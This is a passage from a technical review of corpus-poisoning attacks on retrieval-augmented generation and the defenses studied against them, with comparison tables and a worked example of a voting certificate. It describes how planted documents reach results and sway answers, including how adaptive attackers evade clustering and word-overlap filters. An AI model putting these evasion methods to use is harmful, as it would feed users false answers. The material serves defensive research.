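The same cutoff was much less effective against the attacker who knew four words. Exposure was still 78.0 percent on SciFact, where four words are about half of a typical query, and 22.3 percent on NFCorpus, where they are usually the whole query. No cutoff worked well on both collections, and Sung and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the rule.

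They also tested diversity reranking, which tries to avoid repetition among the results. Their version, maximal marginal relevance, fills the ten places one at a time, each time choosing the document with the highest value of

$$0.7 \times \text{relevance} - 0.3 \times \text{similarity to the closest document already chosen}$$

Exposure stayed at 100 percent on SciFact and 91.0 percent on NFCorpus. The method always chooses the most relevant document first, which is often a planted copy of the query. Reranking may have displaced additional copies, since nDCG under attack rose from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, though only from 0.160 to 0.164 on NFCorpus. It added about 1.5 milliseconds per query.

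### Groups of similar documents

Attackers who want to control an answer often plant several documents that make the same false claim. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 cases in which a query had retrieved such documents. In 896 of them, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the legitimate ones.

GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. It then scores each sufficiently large group G as

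$$S(G) = \frac{\cos(e_q, \mu_G)\,\log(|G|+1)}{\sigma_G}$$

where μ_G is the group's average embedding and σ_G is the average distance of its members from that point. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to σ_G to avoid division by zero.) A large, tight group close to the query gets a high score, and GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest one.

With five planted documents per query, GuardRAG removed 87 to 100 percent of the planted documents that the retriever had returned, depending on the attack and the dataset, and at most 10 percent of the legitimate ones. When the language model was Llama-2-13B and the attack copied the question, GuardRAG reduced the attack success rate from 77–87 percent to 2–8 percent. Jiao and colleagues do not measure exposure, and it cannot be calculated from the removal rate. If the retriever returned all five planted documents each time and GuardRAG removed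 87 percent of them, exposure could be anywhere from 13 percent, if the remaining documents were grouped five to a set of results, to 65 percent, if each was in a different set.

Legitimate documents can also resemble one another. A dozen leaflets giving the same correct advice on flu vaccination would look much like an attack. With no attack, GuardRAG removed 11.4 percent of the retrieved documents. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of the correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6 percent, and answer accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent. The upload tests in *Coverage Is Not Containment* had the same difficulty with legitimate documents on a single topic.

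Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defense fully and planted documents that were less similar to one another. Against this attacker, GuardRAG removed 72 percent of the planted documents and lowered the attack success rate from 77 to 23 percent. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little evidence to use when the retriever returns only a few planted documents. MIRAGE and the attack by Chang and colleagues each plant only one document.

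### Filters with several layers

TRIS applies up to three checks to the top 50 results. The first re-embeds the documents with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second rejects documents whose opening words largely repeat the query. In the third, a language model answers the question without using the retrieved documents, and TRIS rejects documents that contradict that answer. Because the third check is slow, Bin Munir and colleagues recommend running it only when the first two disagree.

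Against documents that contained a near copy of the query, TRIS lowered the attack success rate from 67 to 3 percent on NQ, from 87 to 14 percent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 percent on MS MARCO. On NQ, a planted document ranked first for every query before filtering, and no planted documents remained in the results afterward. Most of the protection came from the second check, which alone lowered the success rate on NQ to 4 percent.

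When planted documents reworded the query instead, the second check caught almost none of them. About 2.5 of the five planted documents passed the first two checks, and the attack succeeded for 32 percent of queries on NQ and 44 percent on HotpotQA. The first check removed an average of 17 documents per query on NQ and 14 on HotpotQA. Since only about five of the 50 documents were planted, it must have removed roughly half of the planted documents and between a quarter and a third of the legitimate ones. The check therefore separates the two poorly, although a language model can often still answer from the documents that remain.

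Adding the third check lowered this attack's success rate on NQ from 32 to 15 percent and raised answer accuracy from 43 to 61 percent, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per query. Running the check every time also raised the simpler attack's success rate on NQ from 3 to 9 percent, apparently because the check discarded some correct documents. On ten questions about events too recent for the language model to know, the third check rejected nothing and so gave no protection. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested an attacker who knows which clustering model or settings TRIS uses.

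*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second search. The system first removes documents that share unusually many or few words with the query. It then answers the question from each remaining document separately and turns each answer into a new search query. The second search excludes the documents that produced those answers. A language model then extracts what looks well supported and combines it with its own knowledge.

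The test used a mixture of three attacks, with five planted documents per question. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 88 to 14 percent on HotpotQA, from 64 to 5 percent on NQ and from 66 to 10 percent on MS MARCO. The second search still returned a planted document for 58 percent of the NQ questions, and for 96 percent without the ban on reusing documents. ShieldRAG therefore lets many planted documents through and relies on the language model to ignore them.

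Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the filter's cutoffs and rewrote the planted documents to pass. Exposure in the second search on HotpotQA rose from 56 to 65 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 20 to 27 percent. ShieldRAG needs nine language model calls per question and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long to answer as an ordinary RAG system.

### Questions the model can answer from memory

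Under this mixed attack, ShieldRAG answered 77 percent of NQ questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for the same language model without documents. On MS MARCO the figures were 80 and 82 percent, and on HotpotQA 57 and 56 percent. With five planted documents per question, the defended system was about as accurate as the model alone. A low attack success rate on such questions may partly result from the model's ability to answer them without documents.

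In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG, an earlier defense that combines clustering with the model's own knowledge, on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional content that the model could not have learned in training. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91 percent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 percent. A model given no documents reached 3.3 percent.

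On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13 percent of the documents, but accuracy fell from 49.1 to 43.7 percent. The model reached 37.2 percent with no documents, so retrieval had added about 12 points, and filtering with TrustRAG eliminated almost half of that gain.

Jung and colleagues had a reason to look for this weakness, because TrustRAG was the most effective defense against their own attack. But the weakness still matters to operators such as the insurer, whose members ask about new drugs and their own policies. The main results for GuardRAG, TRIS and ShieldRAG all come from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, where a language model can answer many questions from memory.

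### Planted documents that do not look alike

Jung and colleagues tested how far existing defenses depend on planted documents containing the query and resembling one another. A simple check for the query stopped three older attacks almost entirely and rarely affected legitimate documents, but it did little against planted documents written without the query. Clustering also worked less well when the planted documents differed more from one another. However, including the query raised the attack's success rate under several other defenses. A check for copied queries can therefore weaken even attacks it doesn't catch, by leading attackers to leave the query out.

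*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied its planted documents differently and tested them on an undefended system and eight defenses. Its attack did at least as well as earlier ones in most of these tests. Its advantage over them was largest against defenses that look for clusters of documents or conflicts between them.

Both studies measure answers more than retrieval, and in both the attacker writes for one known question, but they still weaken the case for treating resemblance between documents as a general sign of poisoning. The 896 cases out of 900 come from three attacks whose designers had not tried to make the documents differ. GRADA, a defense described in Tran and colleagues' survey, also uses similarities between retrieved documents to rank planted ones lower, so it may have the same weakness.

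### Lexical and dense retrieval together

Hybrid search could stop a document that matches a query's embedding but not its words. Thornton (2026) tested this in *Semantic Chameleon* on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each of 50 attacks planted a pair of documents optimized for the dense retriever and succeeded if both reached the top five results. With dense retrieval alone, 38 percent of the attacks succeeded, and 72 percent got at least one document into the top five. When the system added BM25 keyword scores, none succeeded, whether the dense score made up 30, 50 or 70 percent of the total. With only 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

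An attacker who targeted both kinds of retrieval succeeded in 20 to 44 percent of 25 attempts, depending on the weights. That test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the planted pair had less competition than in the full collection. The two results therefore can't show how much protection remains against an adaptive attack.

Hybrid search did not help on Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset. Both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without BM25. Thornton nevertheless reports an attack success rate of zero, because the documents also appeared for unrelated queries and so did not count as stealthy, though users would still have seen them. Thornton attributes the difference to Wikipedia's general vocabulary. Wikipedia also has few articles about getting around a login system, so the planted documents may have had little competition.

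Sung and colleagues found that when planted documents copied the query, exposure was at least as high with BM25 and latent semantic analysis combined as with either alone. A copied query matches on both words and meaning, so adding a second retriever does not screen it out. Hybrid search also barely affected MIRAGE, which writes ordinary prose around predicted questions. Hybrid search seems most useful against text optimized for embeddings alone.

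### Rerankers and more robust retrievers

A reranker usually reads the query and a document together, which allows a finer comparison than two separately computed embeddings. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a small reranker lowered exposure in the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 percent, and two larger ones lowered it to between 68 and 69 percent. With reranking and hybrid search combined, exposure was 67.3 percent and the attack succeeded for 41.5 percent of queries. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds. The study's adaptive attack targeted only the small reranker, so the advantage of the larger ones might not hold against an attack aimed at them.

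Reranking is inherently limited as a defense against planted documents because it ranks documents by relevance, and a false answer to the user's exact question is highly relevant. Jung and colleagues found that this made reranking less effective against documents that contained the query.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests how fragile each document's match to the query is. It slightly alters the document several times, for example by hiding random words, and measures how the retriever's internal response changes. It then lowers the rank of documents with unstable responses, on the theory that optimized text depends on a few features that a small change can break. On NQ and MS MARCO, the share of queries with a planted document in the top 50 fell to around 30 percent, and the effect was stronger on HotpotQA. Yin and colleagues report that the method also helped against the adaptive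 attacks they tried. They do not claim that every planted document is unstable, and there is less reason to expect instability in a well-written false answer.

Instead of checking results, an operator could train the retriever to resist planted text. Li, Lupart and colleagues added their own adversarial documents to a retriever's training. In results they describe as preliminary, fewer attacks succeeded and ordinary retrieval did not get worse. Bin Munir and colleagues object that such training is expensive, has to be repeated as new attacks appear, and is impossible for anyone who rents an embedding model from another company. Choosing a less vulnerable retriever avoids some of these problems, but changing retrievers means embedding the whole corpus again.

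### The defenses compared

The studies in the table below used different attacks, retrievers and collections, so the table is not a ranking of the defenses. Percentages in the second column are exposure unless labeled otherwise.

| Defense | Effect on planted documents | Cost | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the query | Retrieval fell by less than 10% on most collections | An extra rewriting step | Tested; the benefit disappeared |
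| Word-overlap rejection, cutoff 0.40, attacker knows four words | SciFact 94.0 to 5.3%; NFCorpus 90.1 to 0.3% | nDCG 0.465 to 0.082 and 0.267 to 0.065 | Not tested |
| Word-overlap rejection, cutoff 0.95, attacker copies the query | SciFact 100 to 0%; NFCorpus 91.0 to 0% | nDCG 0.465 to 0.440 and 0.267 to 0.134 | Not tested |
| Diversity reranking | No change from 100% and 91.0% | About 1.5 milliseconds | Not tested |
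| GuardRAG | Removed 87 to 100% of retrieved planted documents | Removed up to 10% of legitimate documents under attack, and 35.6% when many were alike | Tested; removed 72% |
| TRIS, first two checks | On NQ, planted documents went from first place for every query to none left | About a quarter to a third of legitimate documents in the test with reworded queries | Tested with reworded queries; half of planted documents remained |
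| ShieldRAG | 58% in the second search on NQ, against 96% if it could reuse documents | 4.6 to 4.9 times slower | Tested on HotpotQA; exposure rose from 56 to 65% |
| Hybrid search against optimized pairs | Both documents in the top five: 38 to 0% on Security Stack Exchange; no change from 100% on FEVER | A second index | Tested on a small sample; 20 to 44% of pairs succeeded |
| Hybrid search against copied queries | SciFact 100% with or without; NFCorpus 91.0%, against 82.4 and 87.6% for its two parts | A second index | Not tested |
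| Small reranker | 84.6 to 73.2%, or 67.3% with hybrid search | 100 to 200 milliseconds | Tested |
| ProGRank | Fell to around 30% in the top 50 on NQ and MS MARCO | Repeated computations for each candidate | Tested; still reduced exposure |

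## From retrieved document to wrong answer

A planted document that reaches the top k still has to change the language model's answer. If the retriever returns one planted page about flu shots in pregnancy and four genuine leaflets, the model may answer from the leaflets, in which case the attack fails.

### Equal exposure, different answers

*PoisonedRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, plants five documents for each question it targets. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that planting so many takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the question. CorruptRAG's attacker must also know the correct answer, because the planted document is written to discredit it. The attacker can usually find out the answer by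 asking the system beforehand.

The researchers limited every attack to one document per question to make the comparison fair, and used 100 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The table shows exposure in the top five and attack success rate, both in percent. The CorruptRAG row uses the version that a language model rewrites to sound more natural.

| Attack | NQ exposure | NQ success | HotpotQA exposure | HotpotQA success | MS MARCO exposure | MS MARCO success |
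|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99 | 69 | 100 | 83 | 97 | 69 |
| CorruptRAG | 98 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 96 |

Exposure was almost the same for all three attacks, so the differences in success came from what the model did with the text. Zhong and colleagues' method produces text that matches the query but makes no claim, and it hardly ever led to the attacker's answer. MIRAGE's advantage over PoisonedRAG also came mostly after retrieval. Across four OpenAI models, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded for 84 to 98 percent of questions and black-box PoisonedRAG for 52 to 83 percent.

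Zhang, Chen and colleagues state that PoisonedRAG works only when its documents outnumber the correct ones in the results. Their own figures suggest that this condition is too strict, since one PoisonedRAG document was enough to produce a wrong answer for more than half of the questions. That document often had few correct ones to compete with, as most questions in a sample of 50 from NQ had fewer than three correct documents in the top five results.

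### Adding correct documents

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested how much this lack of competition matters. They ran 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and on two expanded variants of each. One variant adds a medium number of texts that correctly answer the targeted questions, and the other adds a large number. The system retrieved five documents with Contriever, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

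The benchmark measures retrieval with an F1 score, which combines the share of results that are planted with the share of planted documents that the retriever returns. PoisonedRAG scores a perfect 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible with five results only if the attack planted exactly five documents per question. The F1 score then equals the share of the five results that are planted. The table gives that share and the attack success rate for black-box PoisonedRAG, in percent.

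| Dataset | Places, original | Success, original | Places, medium | Success, medium | Places, large | Success, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 96 | 62 | 48 | 11 | 19 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 81 | 50 | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| MS MARCO | 93 | 81 | 57 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| BoolQ | 96 | 65 | 53 | 35 | 23 | 11 |
| SQuAD | 95 | 91 | 44 | 21 | 12 | 4 |

The added texts pushed some planted documents out of the results and made the remaining ones less effective. On the medium variant of HotpotQA, planted documents took half as many places in the results, and the attack's success rate fell by three quarters. The wording of the planted text still mattered. On the medium variant of NQ, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG took fewer places than PoisonedRAG (40 percent) but succeeded for 50 percent of questions, compared with 11 percent for PoisonedRAG.

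The earlier headline figures therefore apply to attacks on questions that few documents in the corpus answer. They also depend on the answering model. On the original datasets, PoisonedRAG did worse in the benchmark than in its own paper, probably because the benchmark used a different model from the original PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

The expanded variants are not necessarily more realistic than the original datasets, because the added texts answer exactly the questions under attack. The insurer's documents on flu vaccination may resemble the expanded variants, while its documents on a rare drug may resemble the original datasets.

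The benchmark's three trigger-based attacks aim to make the system refuse to answer. They succeeded for 99, 35 and 0 percent of queries on NQ, and for at most 5 percent on the medium variant of NQ. The two weaker attacks did worse than in their original papers.

In the CorruptRAG designers' own test on NQ, adding correct texts reduced CorruptRAG's success only from about 96 to 80 percent, while PoisonedRAG's fell from 69 to 14 percent. In the benchmark, the success of the simpler version of CorruptRAG fell from 89 to 14 percent on the medium variant. Its planted documents made up only 7 percent of the retrieved documents there, so most of the failures occurred because the planted documents weren't retrieved. The two results would be compatible if the planted documents were still retrieved in the designers' test.

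Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested seven defenses. On the original NQ, five left PoisonedRAG's success rate between 57 and 62 percent, compared with 62 percent without a defense. RobustRAG lowered it to 31 percent and TrustRAG to 5 percent. The researchers conclude that current defenses do not give robust protection. TrustRAG's result looks better than this conclusion suggests, but NQ suits it much better than the fictional content on which it failed in the *CamoDocs* test.

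### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defense that limits how much each planted document can affect the answer once that document reaches the model. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved document, so each planted document can corrupt only one of the answers that the system then combines.

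For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote of the answers the model gives from each document alone. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "safe" and "yes, pregnant women can have it" mean the same thing but share no words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per document, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents. Another version builds the answer one token at a time. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token when reading each document alone.

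Because each document has limited influence, a defender can sometimes prove that no planted text could change the answer. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds even against an attacker who knows the query, the documents and the defense.

### A certificate for ten votes

Suppose the retriever returns ten documents for the flu question. Seven lead to the right answer. The other three each lead to a different wrong answer, one of which is the attacker's. The attacker then replaces r of the ten documents. In the worst case, all r come from the seven correct ones and all their replacements lead to the attacker's answer. That leaves 7 − r documents for the right answer and 1 + r for the attacker's.

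With two replacements, the right answer still wins by 5 to 3. With three, the vote is tied at 4 to 4, and the rule for breaking ties decides the result. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the leader is safe when

$$a - r > b + r, \quad \text{or} \quad a - b > 2r$$

Here a − b is 6, so the certificate covers at most two replacements. If two of the three wrong documents had agreed with each other, the runner-up would have had two votes. The right answer would then still have led by 5 to 4 after two replacements, but a third would have reversed the result.

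Xiang and colleagues use a slightly more generous condition, because new documents push out the lowest-ranked ones rather than ones the attacker chooses. If the three wrong documents ranked last, three planted ones would take their places, and the right answer would win 7 to 3.

With ten documents, the lead a − b is at most ten, so the condition a − b > 2r cannot hold for five or more replacements, even if all ten documents originally agreed. The guarantee therefore does not apply to attacks like the one in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, where coordinated documents took all ten places. No legitimate document would be left to vote, and the attacker would decide the outcome.

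The same limit helps explain why RobustRAG did only moderately well in the benchmark. PoisonedRAG's documents held 96 percent of the places in the results on NQ, far more than any certificate can cover. Whether the certificate applies depends on the number of planted documents among the results, which an operator cannot observe directly. The certificate is more useful after filters have removed some of them.

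### What RobustRAG guarantees in practice

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with one planted document among ten, using 100 questions per dataset for the question-answering tests. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer would stay correct. It was 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions about recent news, 31 to 38 percent for free-text questions about recent news, and 26 to 36 percent on NQ. Certified accuracy fell as the number of planted documents rose and reached zero at five.

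These figures are minimums, and accuracy against a real attack can be much higher. With the model Mistral-7B and the keyword version of the defense, certified accuracy on the free-text news questions was 38 percent. When the researchers added a PoisonedRAG document, the defended system answered 72 percent of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15 percent. Without the defense, the system answered 16 percent correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 80 percent. When there was no attack, accuracy was 71 percent with the defense and 69 percent without it.

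RobustRAG made ten model calls, but each read only one document, so it took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Letting the model read documents in small groups generally improves ordinary accuracy but weakens the guarantee, because one planted document then corrupts the whole group's answer.

Answering from each document separately is poorly suited to questions that require facts from several. Xiang and colleagues suggested splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this. Their certification procedure requires clean documents and the correct answer, so the insurer could use it to evaluate a system on test questions but not to check a live answer.

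### Choosing documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflicts before the model writes its final answer, by looking for the largest group of retrieved documents in which no two contradict each other. In graph theory, this is the maximum independent set problem, with each document as a point and a line joining any two that conflict. If seven leaflets say the flu shot is safe and three planted pages say it is not, the seven leaflets form the largest such group.

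The method also favors documents with signs of reliability, such as a high rank in the search results. For long lists of results, it draws smaller samples in which reliable documents appear more often, then combines the outcomes. Shen and colleagues prove that both procedures are robust under certain assumptions, and report that accuracy stays high without an attack.

Whether rank is a good sign of reliability depends on the search system. Xiang and Wu worked on both defenses, but their earlier paper rejects rank as evidence because attackers can manipulate it. Web search that considers a site's reputation may produce more trustworthy rankings. A dense retriever ranks by similarity alone, which many attacks optimize. Consistency also fails as a test when most of the retrieved documents are planted, because the largest group that agrees may be the attacker's.

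### Averaging embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines documents before the model answers, which avoids a separate model call per document. By default, the system retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by its documents' embeddings and finds the group at the center of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. It then gives the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of the text. The idea is that groups without a planted document resemble one another and form the majority.

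For K retrieved documents, ε planted ones and groups of n, clean groups are the majority only if

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

With the default settings, one planted document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than half. The guarantee therefore covers one planted document out of eight, whereas a unanimous vote among eight could withstand three. The main tests used exactly one. A later test used 20 documents and a poisoning rate of 20 percent, which presumably means four planted documents. Clean groups would then have been just short of a majority. The attack still succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, so the method can work beyond its guarantee.

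The guarantee also covers only how far an attack can move the combined embedding, measured as an angle, and does not establish that the answer stays correct. The limit is loose as well. Under attack, it averaged between 48 and 134 degrees depending on the model, dataset and attack, and embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. To show that the method picks a clean group, Tan and colleagues also assume that groups with a planted document lie clearly apart from the clean ones. A planted leaflet that copies a genuine one and changes a single fact might not meet that assumption.

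The measured results are better than the guarantee suggests. The table compares PRA-RAG with the keyword version of RobustRAG when one of eight documents came from PoisonedRAG. All figures are percentages.

| Model and dataset | RobustRAG accuracy | PRA-RAG accuracy | RobustRAG attack success | PRA-RAG attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, NQ | 66 | 62 | 9 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 66 | 63 | 12 | 1 |
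| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 56 | 37 | 24 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, NQ | 40 | 49 | 8 | 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 40 | 68 | 7 | 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 31 | 49 | 10 | 0 |

Without a defense, accuracy was 17 to 35 percent and the attack success rate was 18 to 48 percent. PRA-RAG always produced the attacker's answer less often than RobustRAG did, but with Mistral-7B it also gave fewer correct answers. A system with a low attack success rate can therefore still give other wrong answers or refuse to answer.

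PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, and RobustRAG took 26 to 27 seconds in the same test. Xiang and colleagues had measured 1.2 to 1.7 seconds for RobustRAG's keyword method on short-answer questions, so the size of PRA-RAG's advantage probably depends on the hardware and software. With 16 documents, PRA-RAG took about 68 seconds, or 11 seconds if it examined a random sample of 200 groups.

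### Keeping documents apart inside the model

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to process each token partly in light of the tokens before it. In ordinary RAG, the retrieved documents form one continuous text, so a planted page can affect how the model processes the leaflets after it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) describes a defense that blocks attention between documents. Each document's tokens draw only on that document and the instructions before it, while the question and the answer still draw on everything.

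This defense has no formal guarantee. To measure its effect independently of exposure, the researchers put planted documents directly into the results. With Llama-8B and one planted document out of five, the attack success rate fell from 68 to 41 percent on HotpotQA, from 47 to 20 percent on TriviaQA and from 41 to 17 percent on NQ. Accuracy on these datasets rose from 15 to 23, from 54 to 69 and from 33 to 37 percent, respectively.

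Why the defense works is not fully clear. Dekel and colleagues argue that planted text interferes with the model's processing of genuine documents, and their measurements support this. In the main test, however, the planted document came last, and these models process each token using only earlier ones, so it could not have affected the processing of the other documents. The benefit may instead come from preventing the model from using the genuine documents when it processes the planted one. In a separate comparison, the defense helped regardless of the planted document's position.

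The method was less effective against several planted documents. When three out of ten documents were planted on NQ, it reduced attack success only from 55 to 43 percent, and accuracy stayed at 20 percent. Combining it with RAGDefender, a filter that first removes suspicious documents, lowered attack success to 14 percent and raised accuracy to 34 percent. With RAGDefender alone, attack success was higher, at 20 percent, but so was accuracy, at 38 percent. Sparse attention also did better than ordinary attention against attackers who could see the genuine documents or revise their text after seeing the system's response.

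Blocking attention between documents reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. On HotpotQA questions that require at least two documents, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model, when the models received only the relevant documents. After brief training on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, all three models did at least as well as the originals, and Llama rose from 71 to 92 percent. Some of that gain may come from practice on the dataset, since Dekel and colleagues did not give the original models the same training. The defense also requires control over the model's attention, which operators normally lack when they use a commercial model through an online interface.
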